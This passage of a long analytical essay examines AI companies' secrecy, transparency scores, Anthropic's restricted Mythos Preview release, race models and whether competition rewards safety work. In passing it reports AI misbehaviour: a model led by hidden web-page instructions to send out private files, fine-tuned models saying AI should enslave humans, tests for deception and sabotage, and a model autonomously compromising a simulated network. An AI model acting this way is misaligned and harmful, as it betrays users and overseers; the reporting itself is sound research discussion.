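Anthropic says the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used in the search. It also says the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The results on unseen tests are more informative than the 85% figure, because a model can learn to pass one test without becoming more honest elsewhere.

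Some of this work comes with code. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, released a program that finds and corrects safety failures with little human help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, released one that runs experiments on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They reported that it outperformed human researchers. A rival could probably adapt such a program to make models more capable, so Anthropic sometimes gives away work with commercial uses. The release also benefits Anthropic commercially, because the program needs a capable model to run it and Anthropic sells one.

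Anthropic reveals much less about how it trains the models it sells. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, other datasets, and text written by other models. It says further training brought the model's behaviour into line with Claude's constitution, but summarises that process without giving the recipe. Readers of Anthropic's alignment papers therefore can't tell which of the published methods the company uses in Claude.

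Interpretability research has a similar limit. In 2025, Anthropic published studies that traced some of the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers. It then released software that outsiders can use to trace other companies' open-weight models, but they can't repeat the Claude studies without Claude's weights. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 avoids this problem because anyone can download the Gemma models it was made for.

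Publishing a behaviour specification gives rivals little advantage, because they can already see how the model behaves by using it. The specification lets customers and critics check whether the model acts as the developer promised, but it doesn't show them how the developer produced that behaviour.

Companies are less consistent about system cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. The same month, Fortune reported that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager". The delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

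Developers have a good safety reason to withhold the exact workings of their safeguards. Someone with a copy of a filter could privately test thousands of disguised requests until one got through. That reason doesn't apply to the filter's error rate. Publishing it would let the public judge how well the filter works without helping an attacker much.

Training data is the least open area. The three companies post summaries of it, but AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* links those summaries to a California law that took effect in January 2026.

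### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured these disclosures since 2023. Their latest report, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), gives each of 13 companies one point for every item it discloses from a list of 100 about its main model. Of these items, 34 concern the resources and methods used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

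The average final score was about 41. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. One passage of the paper lists Anthropic's score as 43, but only 46 fits the reported average. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025: Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

The results by subject support the general pattern. The table shows the share of items that each company disclosed in seven areas.

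| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of training data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Computing power used in training | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Where training data came from | 25% | 8% | 33% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks and risk tests | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | 100% | 75% | 75% |

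Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed at most three of the 34 items on how they built their models. They did far better on risks and safeguards, but Google did not.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Much of this fall may come from changes in how the score was measured. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, made several others stricter, and added four companies that all scored below the average. Among the companies in both editions, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The stricter items alone could easily have caused a loss of 5 or 6 points.

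There is firmer evidence that some companies became more secretive. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled its 2025 entry from public sources.

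Fear of lawsuits may also explain this secrecy, alongside safety and competition. Wan and colleagues point out that authors and publishers are suing several developers over their training data, which discourages all developers from revealing theirs. They add that reporting a risk could make a developer easier to sue if that risk later harms a customer. Fear of lawsuits would better explain why a company withholds the sources of its data than why it withholds the amount of computing power it used.

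Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mostly on how much each company values it, since IBM, in the same industry, disclosed every item on how it built its model. But IBM has less reason to withhold this information than a frontier company does. It estimates that its model cost about $10 million, so its recipe is worth little to a company trying to build a frontier model, and it sells mainly to businesses that want assurances about training data. Wan and colleagues also note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose these things and stay in business, but not how much disclosure would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI commercially.

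The score is also a poor measure of safety. Each item counts for one point, whether it concerns water use or tests for dangerous abilities, and a company earns the point for disclosing a result even if it is bad. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers scored best on subjects such as capabilities and basic information about the model, where disclosure helps customers use the product.

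### Google DeepMind's rules on publication

Google DeepMind built its reputation on published science. Google researchers published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. OpenAI and others then used that design to compete with Google. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required authors to get several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

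A six-month delay fits the commercial incentive to hold a method back only while it gives a lead, though it would also allow time to check a paper for dangerous information. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more troubling claim by researchers, that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

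Concern for its reputation can explain why a company would hold back either kind of paper, but protecting its technical lead can't, because neither would help a rival copy Gemini. Safety could justify a delay while a developer fixes a flaw, and a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does publish work on security flaws once the affected companies have had time to respond. The accounts come from anonymous staff, some of whom had left, and outsiders can't see the unpublished papers. If the accounts are right, the public record of a model's weaknesses is incomplete in a way that favours the developer.

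### Why secrecy could make AI safer

The risk of misuse is the simplest reason for secrecy. A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can block a user or add a safeguard the day it discovers a problem.

A government could also steal a model's weights and use them for surveillance or attacks on computer networks. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how many people know where the weights are and how it protects them. But this reason for secrecy also has limits, since eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index gave a useful description of how they guard against theft of their weights. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

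A subtler reason for withholding methods is that publishing them helps rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time for safety work. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and needs four months for extra safety work on a new system. It can do the work and still release first. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to two months, it would lose first place by doing the same work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore argued that openness about source code and science could intensify a race, and might leave the winner no time for any safety measure that causes a delay.

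This argument depends on whether the developer uses its lead for safety work. The six months that would allow for more of that work would also bring in higher revenue. If the developer releases each model as soon as it is ready to sell, secrecy has protected its revenue without adding any safety work. Rivals may also catch up without reading the leader's papers, in which case secrecy protects little.

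Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness and thought that openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and long run. The three companies roughly follow this distinction by publishing alignment research and behaviour specifications while keeping their training recipes secret. The distinction is hard to apply to a method that makes a model both safer and more capable.

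In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose judging each publication by how much it would help people who want to cause harm and how much it would help those who want to prevent it. Attackers gain little if they would soon have found the information anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if the information lets them develop an effective remedy and spread it quickly.

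Security researchers often publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. This usually works because one fix can protect millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI research might be different. If a paper explains how to write more persuasive fraudulent messages, no one can send out a fix that makes people harder to fool.

The case for withholding depends on the item. A method for making models more honest is of little use to a criminal but very useful to other developers. The details of a test for knowledge of biological weapons could give an attacker useful hints, and companies can share them privately with the few people who need them. The amount of computing power behind a model is of no direct use to a criminal, though it could help a well-funded rival decide what to build.

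### What secrecy costs safety research

Secrecy makes developers repeat each other's work. Three companies might each spend a year learning that the same training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, and a fourth might still use that method. Companies can reduce this duplication by sharing findings privately. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and flaws. Private sharing leaves out academics and smaller developers, and the public cannot check what the members shared.

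Secrecy also prevents replication, in which other scientists repeat a study to check its result. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released what others would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for its tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If the overlap is large, a model may do well because it has memorised the answers, so a high score on a safety test would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

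Open research has uncovered a safety problem that the companies had not reported. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, mostly from outside the large companies, found that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. They found the effect in GPT-4o, which OpenAI let customers retrain, and in open-weight models. OpenAI then studied the effect inside its own models and published a way to detect and reverse it. The researchers did not need to know how OpenAI had built GPT-4o, but they did need to be able to retrain it.

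The third drawback of secrecy is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies know how to build the most capable systems, those companies decide who may use them and on what terms. One advantage of openness, according to Bostrom, is that it makes a monopoly on advanced AI less likely. A defender of secrecy can reply that a careless race is the greater danger, and that governments can regulate a few known companies more easily than thousands of anonymous users. But to regulate those companies well, governments need to find out what they are doing, and secrecy makes that harder.

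These costs make the case against secrecy strongest for safety research, because publishing it helps many developers and few criminals. The case is weaker for the weights of a dangerous model, because no one can undo their release. Training recipes are harder to judge because the benefit of outside checks and the danger of helping rivals move faster may both be large.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI was the first of these companies to publicly give safety as a reason for withholding a model. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. It released a small version but held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

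OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. During those nine months, it shared the model with researchers at several universities, who studied how convincing its text was and how to detect it. Two recent graduates of Brown University built and released a copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

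The delay gave researchers time to study detection, and OpenAI couldn't have known in February that misuse would be rare, so the outcome doesn't prove that the caution was pointless. However, withholding the weights kept others from matching the model for only about six months. The commercial motive was fairly weak, since OpenAI sold no product based on GPT-2. But OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a month after the announcement, and the attention may have helped it raise money.

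By March 2023, OpenAI was selling its models and had a large investment from Microsoft. Its technical report on GPT-4 described the model's risks at length but gave no details of its size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which detail.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in an interview with The Verge that month. He said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became more capable. His ranking is unusually good evidence of the company's motives, because he had a strong incentive to give the more flattering answer that safety came first. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much of its research.

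### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to sell it to the general public. Its system card says the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

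When Anthropic later added more partners, it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling generally.

According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, so the company gave up sales that its rules allowed. But it had set no threshold in advance for outsiders to judge the decision by, and it could have reversed the decision without breaking its rules.

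Sam Altman of OpenAI called the announcement "fear-based marketing", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers selected customers a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so he had a commercial reason to play down its model. His comparison leaves out that Anthropic funded much of Glasswing itself, through credits for using the model. But free credits are a common way to win customers, and a company that describes its product as too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. The announcement could be fear-based marketing even if the danger was real.

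The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was "a step up" from earlier frontier models, at a time when such models were already improving quickly. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges, which required breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack that took over a whole corporate network, which no earlier model had done, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

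The simulated network had no security staff or monitoring software to stop the attack. Quinn noted in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but they don't confirm the larger claim that a general release would have been dangerous. That danger depends on how well real organisations defend themselves and how quickly they repair flaws.

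Sceptics also argue, according to Epoch AI's compilation of the public evidence, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview, but there are other possible explanations for the lack of a catastrophe. OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped attackers, Glasswing's partners may already have repaired the most serious flaws, or attackers may need longer to learn how to use such a model. The developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and considered the extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

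In June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The speed suggests that either the safeguards were easier to build than Anthropic had implied or it was eager to start selling. But Anthropic had said in April that it would develop new safeguards and eventually release models of this class widely, so the release followed its plan. It also kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

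Fable 5's safeguards serve both safety and commercial purposes. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the model is identical to Mythos 5 except that it doesn't respond to requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gives worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI. The limits on biology and chemistry have an obvious safety purpose. The limit on distillation protects Anthropic's revenue, although it may also prevent someone from making a copy without the safeguards. Worse answers about building AI could slow a dangerous race, but they also put Anthropic's competitors at a disadvantage, because its own researchers can use a better version.

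### Three tests of motive

A company's explanation can't settle whether safety or commercial motives mattered more, because a company that cared only about revenue would also cite safety. Its conduct gives better evidence. Readers can ask whether the company would withhold the same item if it had no rivals, whether it shares the item with governments or vetted researchers who need it for safety work and won't use it to compete, and whether it releases the item once the item has lost its commercial value.

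Each test can mislead. The first relies on a hypothetical situation, and it is unfair to a developer that sincerely fears a race, since a race requires rivals. A company could pass the second by sharing only with outsiders likely to be favourable. The third can take years, and an item may still be dangerous after it stops being profitable. The tests are most useful when all three give the same result.

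The details missing from the GPT-4 report do badly on the first test. A fraudster or terrorist couldn't use GPT-4's parameter count or the type of chip that trained it. The information was useful mainly to organisations with enough money to train a similar model. OpenAI could say it didn't want to speed those organisations up, but Sutskever's interview suggests this was the smaller part of its reasoning.

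OpenAI let more than 50 outside experts examine GPT-4's behaviour before release, which did not require it to reveal how it had built the model. It also said in its GPT-4 report that it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosing more. It did not name these third parties, so outsiders couldn't confirm whether they received the details.

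By the end of 2024, other companies had released open-weight models that matched the original GPT-4 on many tests, along with papers describing how they had built them. This removed most of the safety reason for keeping GPT-4's design secret. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 without publishing the missing details. Four months later it published the design of its open-weight gpt-oss models, so it evidently did not consider such information dangerous in itself. It may have kept GPT-4's details secret because they gave clues to its newer models or because it was defending lawsuits over its training data, and either reason protects the company more than the public.

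The case for restricting Mythos Preview holds up much better. Anthropic would have had reason to limit access even without rivals, because criminals and hostile states would still attack computer networks. It gave the model to government bodies for testing, and the UK institute published findings that Anthropic did not control. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models, were among the first Glasswing partners. Their early access makes it unlikely that Anthropic mainly wanted to keep the model from competitors, although both are also important business partners of Anthropic.

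It is too early to say what Anthropic will do when the model has no commercial value left, but the release of Fable 5 is partial evidence. Anthropic started selling the model's general abilities within about two months but kept restricting the ones it had called dangerous. Security companies would probably have paid well for unrestricted access, so these limits have cost Anthropic some revenue.

The better result for Mythos Preview applies only to access to the model. Anthropic also withheld the training recipe, as it does for models it considers safe enough to sell to anyone. The danger of cyberattacks was a reason to limit who could use Mythos Preview, but it can't explain why Anthropic withholds the recipes for all its models.

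## Does competition reward or punish a careful developer?

Competition rewards safety work that helps a paying customer and punishes safety work that mainly helps everyone else. A bank that lets a model handle customers' accounts will pay for one that follows instructions and keeps data private. Hardly anyone pays more for a model because its developer spent three months checking whether it could help someone start a pandemic, although those checks protect far more people.

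### Three kinds of safety work

Product safety is the work that customers pay for. It makes a model reliable and hard to turn against its users, for example by hiding instructions in a web page for the model to send out private files. Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can control and understand fits this work best. A developer whose model leaks files will lose customers to a competitor whose model doesn't.

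Safety work that improves a developer's reputation brings in money less directly. A developer that publishes good research on deception in models may find it easier to recruit researchers, reassure a cautious buyer or gain a regulator's trust. These rewards depend on what outsiders can see, so a well-written paper earns more goodwill than months of unpublicized tests that find nothing, even if the tests do more to prevent harm.

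Public safety work mostly benefits people who are neither the developer's customers nor its owners. It includes delaying a model to test it for dangerous abilities, preparing for the chance that a future model escapes human control, and giving useful safety methods to rivals. Markets supply too little of this work because the developer pays the whole cost and receives only a small part of the benefit.

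Suppose a test lowers the chance of an accident by one in 10,000, and the accident would cause $10 trillion in damage. The test is worth $1 billion to society. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its owners can lose at most that amount in the accident, so the test is worth only $50 million to them. If the test and the delay it causes cost $200 million, the owners lose money by running it, although society would gain five times that amount.

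Rivals also benefit from a developer's caution without sharing the expense. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News. A developer that prevents such an incident therefore protects its competitors too, but it can still be hurt by a competitor's carelessness.

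The same work can belong to more than one category. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons mainly protects the public, but it also spares the developer a scandal. This makes it hard to tell how much public safety work a company does. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not give its spending on safety research, described the returns as unclear, and said "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. That is plausible for product safety, but a company that relied on market rewards to guide its public safety work would do too little of it.

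### Safetywashing

A developer can also appear to be making progress on safety when its models are simply becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single number for general capability, which accounted for about three quarters of the differences between models on those tests. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

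Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its score by training a larger model that knew more, without working specifically on honesty. Other benchmarks, including some tests of bias, had little connection with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were rated less safe because they knew more.

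How closely calibration scores followed capability also depended on the measure. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model is right more often, so it followed capability almost perfectly, while a measure of calibration alone hardly did. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety. They propose that safety research concentrate on goals that researchers can separate from general capability.

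A model that makes fewer medical errors harms fewer patients, even if it makes fewer errors because it is larger. But competition already pushes developers to make such improvements, so they are poor evidence that a company is doing more for safety than its commercial interest requires.

These numbers describe 2024 models, and researchers have since designed benchmarks that avoid the problem. In 2025, several of the same researchers published MASK, which measures honesty separately from knowledge by first establishing what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. The system cards of 2025 and 2026 also report more tests of behaviours such as deception and sabotage. A more capable model may be better at these behaviours and also engage in them less often.

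### A model of the race

Caution puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when a rival can use the delay to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

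Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

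Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9, both teams know this, and enmity is full. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is also 0.6. B can then choose a safety level just under 0.3, score just over 0.6 and win. B's AI would probably cause a disaster, but B prefers a roughly 30% chance of success to A's victory, which it values at nothing. To prevent this, A has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.9. B can't beat that even if it takes no precautions, so A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

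If enmity is only 0.5, A can keep its safety level at 0.6. B could still win with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because it would value A's victory at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose each team knows only that its own capability and its rival's lie between 0 and 1.5. At full enmity, both choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If either team lowered its level slightly, its better chance of winning would exactly offset the lost safety. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, so A chooses 0.6 and wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

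The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities between 0 and 1.5 that the teams might have.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three teams, full enmity | 50% | 63% | 63% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, and adding a third team increases it. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less on average when it lowers its safety level. A higher maximum capability would also reduce the danger, because skill would decide more races and corner-cutting would decide fewer.

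*Racing to the precipice* concludes that information makes the race more dangerous. Its example gives only weak support to developers that keep their capabilities secret, because most of the increase in danger comes from teams learning their own capabilities, which secrecy can't prevent. Learning a rival's capability as well raises the danger by only two percentage points with two teams and full enmity, and lowers it at half enmity, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

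What developers keep secret also differs from what is secret in the model. They advertise what their AI systems can do, because customers won't pay for abilities they don't know about, and they hide their methods. Hiding methods can help the leading developer stay ahead, but this makes the race safer only if that developer uses its lead to take precautions, as the leader does in the model.

The model leaves out other features of a market. Its teams run one race with one winner, whereas the second-best AI company can still earn billions of dollars and try again with its next model. The teams can't make agreements, and no customer, court or regulator punishes them for recklessness. The model fits a final race to a decisive technology better than it fits the market of 2026, though some people at these companies think such a race may be close.

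### When law, liability and customers make caution pay

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the ordinary pressures that societies use to make companies careful. Customers avoid products that might hurt them, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators set minimum standards. A carmaker that skimps on brakes can expect to lose sales, pay damages and recall its cars, so it normally has good commercial reasons to fit brakes that work.

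Each of these pressures is weaker for advanced AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A court usually acts after the harm, when it may be hard to prove which model caused it. Regulators may know less about the technology than the companies they regulate. In the earlier example, full legal liability wouldn't make the $200 million test profitable, because a company worth $500 billion can't pay $10 trillion in damages. A regulator could solve this problem by requiring the test in advance. Compulsory insurance could also help if insurers could cover the loss, but Anthropic's prospectus suggests they can't.

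Where these pressures fail, companies face a collective action problem. All of them might prefer that everyone be careful, yet each might gain by being less careful than the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by exploiting others' caution.

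They add that companies may misjudge their own interests. A company that thinks only about its position relative to rivals will overlook the losses it would share with them in a disaster. In the race model's terms, it has more enmity than its real interests justify, and better information about those interests could make it more cautious.

Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they had some interest in a solution that left companies free to act. But they did not argue that the market would be enough, and they recommended opening AI development to more oversight. Their analysis is useful in practice because it shows that competition has no fixed effect on safety. A developer would be at less of a competitive disadvantage if a law made every developer run the same test than if it chose to run the test alone.

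### Have good practices spread?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic aims to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something AI companies compete on. He calls this a race to the top. Commercial success matters to the plan because large companies set norms. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that he hopes Anthropic's weight will help him influence the industry's direction.

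For the theory to be right, rivals must adopt a careful developer's practices, and competition must be the reason. Rivals have adopted several of these practices.

| Practice | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Framework linking safeguards to capability | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI (in draft), February 2025 |
| Published principles for a general assistant's behaviour | May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 |
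| Large-scale search for concepts inside a language model | October 2023 | OpenAI, June 2024; Google DeepMind, July 2024 |
| Stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |

The second part is harder to show. Anthropic's best example is safety frameworks, because OpenAI published one only three months after Anthropic did. But the research group now called METR was promoting the idea to several companies at the time, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next one. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month they were due. A California law has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework since January 2026.

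Competition could explain why OpenAI adopted a framework quickly, but government pressure better explains why Meta and xAI adopted theirs. Defenders of the race to the top can reply that lawmakers found it easier to require frameworks because some companies had already shown that frameworks were workable. If so, Anthropic's example still helped, though rivals adopted the practice because governments, rather than customers, demanded it.

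Shared staff are a better explanation for interpretability research. Chris Olah worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so both companies already knew about the field. Anthropic's results may still have persuaded them to invest more in it. The companies may have added safeguards against biological weapons because their models became capable enough to need them at about the same time.

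Other developers have also influenced Anthropic. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published a similar document for Claude 2 that July. Google DeepMind described rules for a research chatbot, Sparrow, in 2022, before Anthropic published its constitution. The industry may therefore be learning from several developers rather than following one careful company.

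None of the four practices in the table requires a developer to give up much revenue. A framework or a set of principles costs little to write, and safeguards against biological weapons leave the rest of the product available. Being willing to stop training costs far more, and that practice did not spread. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause under certain conditions, partly because it saw little sense in committing alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

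The record supports a modest version of the race to the top, in which rivals copy practices that are cheap, visible or useful to customers. A successful company can probably speed up this copying. There is little evidence so far that competition alone will spread an expensive practice that mainly benefits the public.

### Did careful founders make the race faster?

A harsher criticism is that people who feared the race did much to start it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had warned about the risks of advanced AI before the company existed. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly so that Google, which had bought DeepMind, would not control the technology alone. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic and, later, Safe Superintelligence. Each group wanted a safer developer at the frontier but also added a competitor, which in the race model usually makes disaster more likely.

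*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Each new Claude model raises the standard that rivals have to match. A company can raise safety standards and speed up capability at the same time, so evidence that Anthropic raised safety standards does not settle whether its overall effect was good.

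The founders' defenders reply that powerful AI was coming anyway. Google had the computers, the money and DeepMind before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, its researchers designed the transformer, and governments and other companies had their own reasons to invest. This is a good reply to the claim that careful founders caused the race, but a weaker one to the claim that they sped it up, because an inevitable technology can still arrive several years earlier than it otherwise would have.

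Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. By the same reasoning, a company that brought those levels a year closer would have done a lot of harm. Amodei partly answers this by arguing that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If he is right, the time lost to Anthropic's early contribution to the race would have produced little safety research. But his argument doesn't apply to the company's contribution in 2025 and 2026, when the models had become much more useful to study.

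Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Estimating its effect would mean weighing the research it produced and the practices it spread against the investment and competition it attracted. Most of the people best informed about both sides work for companies with an interest in the answer.

### Can a company stay at the frontier without maximising profit?

A related argument is that the founders' intentions hardly matter, because only companies that behave as profit-maximisers will stay at the frontier. The economist Armen Alchian made the general point in 1950 that competition keeps the firms that make profits and removes the others, whatever their managers were trying to do. In AI, a company that gives up revenue for safety can buy less computing power, so its next model is worse and it loses more revenue. On this view, the companies that survive may talk about safety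 but will have given up little revenue for it.

Anthropic told investors in a filing that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that lack "similar constraints", Yeni Şafak reported. Wang and Soni add that the company divides limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that it regards a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. If the company must release models frequently to survive, a long delay for safety threatens its position even when it can afford the delay.

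The admission is limited evidence, because companies list risk factors partly to protect themselves legally, and the filing doesn't estimate how large the slowdown would be. But it is more credible than a favourable claim would be, because it goes against the company's usual message that safety and commercial success support each other.

There are good replies to the selection argument. Competition removes unprofitable firms quickly only when margins are thin and capital is scarce. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it could pay for a lot of safety work that earned nothing. Caution may also attract researchers who would not work for a careless company, and a few excellent researchers can be worth more than the computing power their salaries would buy. Finally, founders who control a company can accept lower profits than outside shareholders would.

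Anthropic's success does not prove either side right. It may show that a careful company can win, or that Anthropic won because it was no more careful than competition allowed. Under either explanation, Anthropic would invest in reliable models and publish safety research. The explanations differ only on what it would do when caution costs a lot of revenue.

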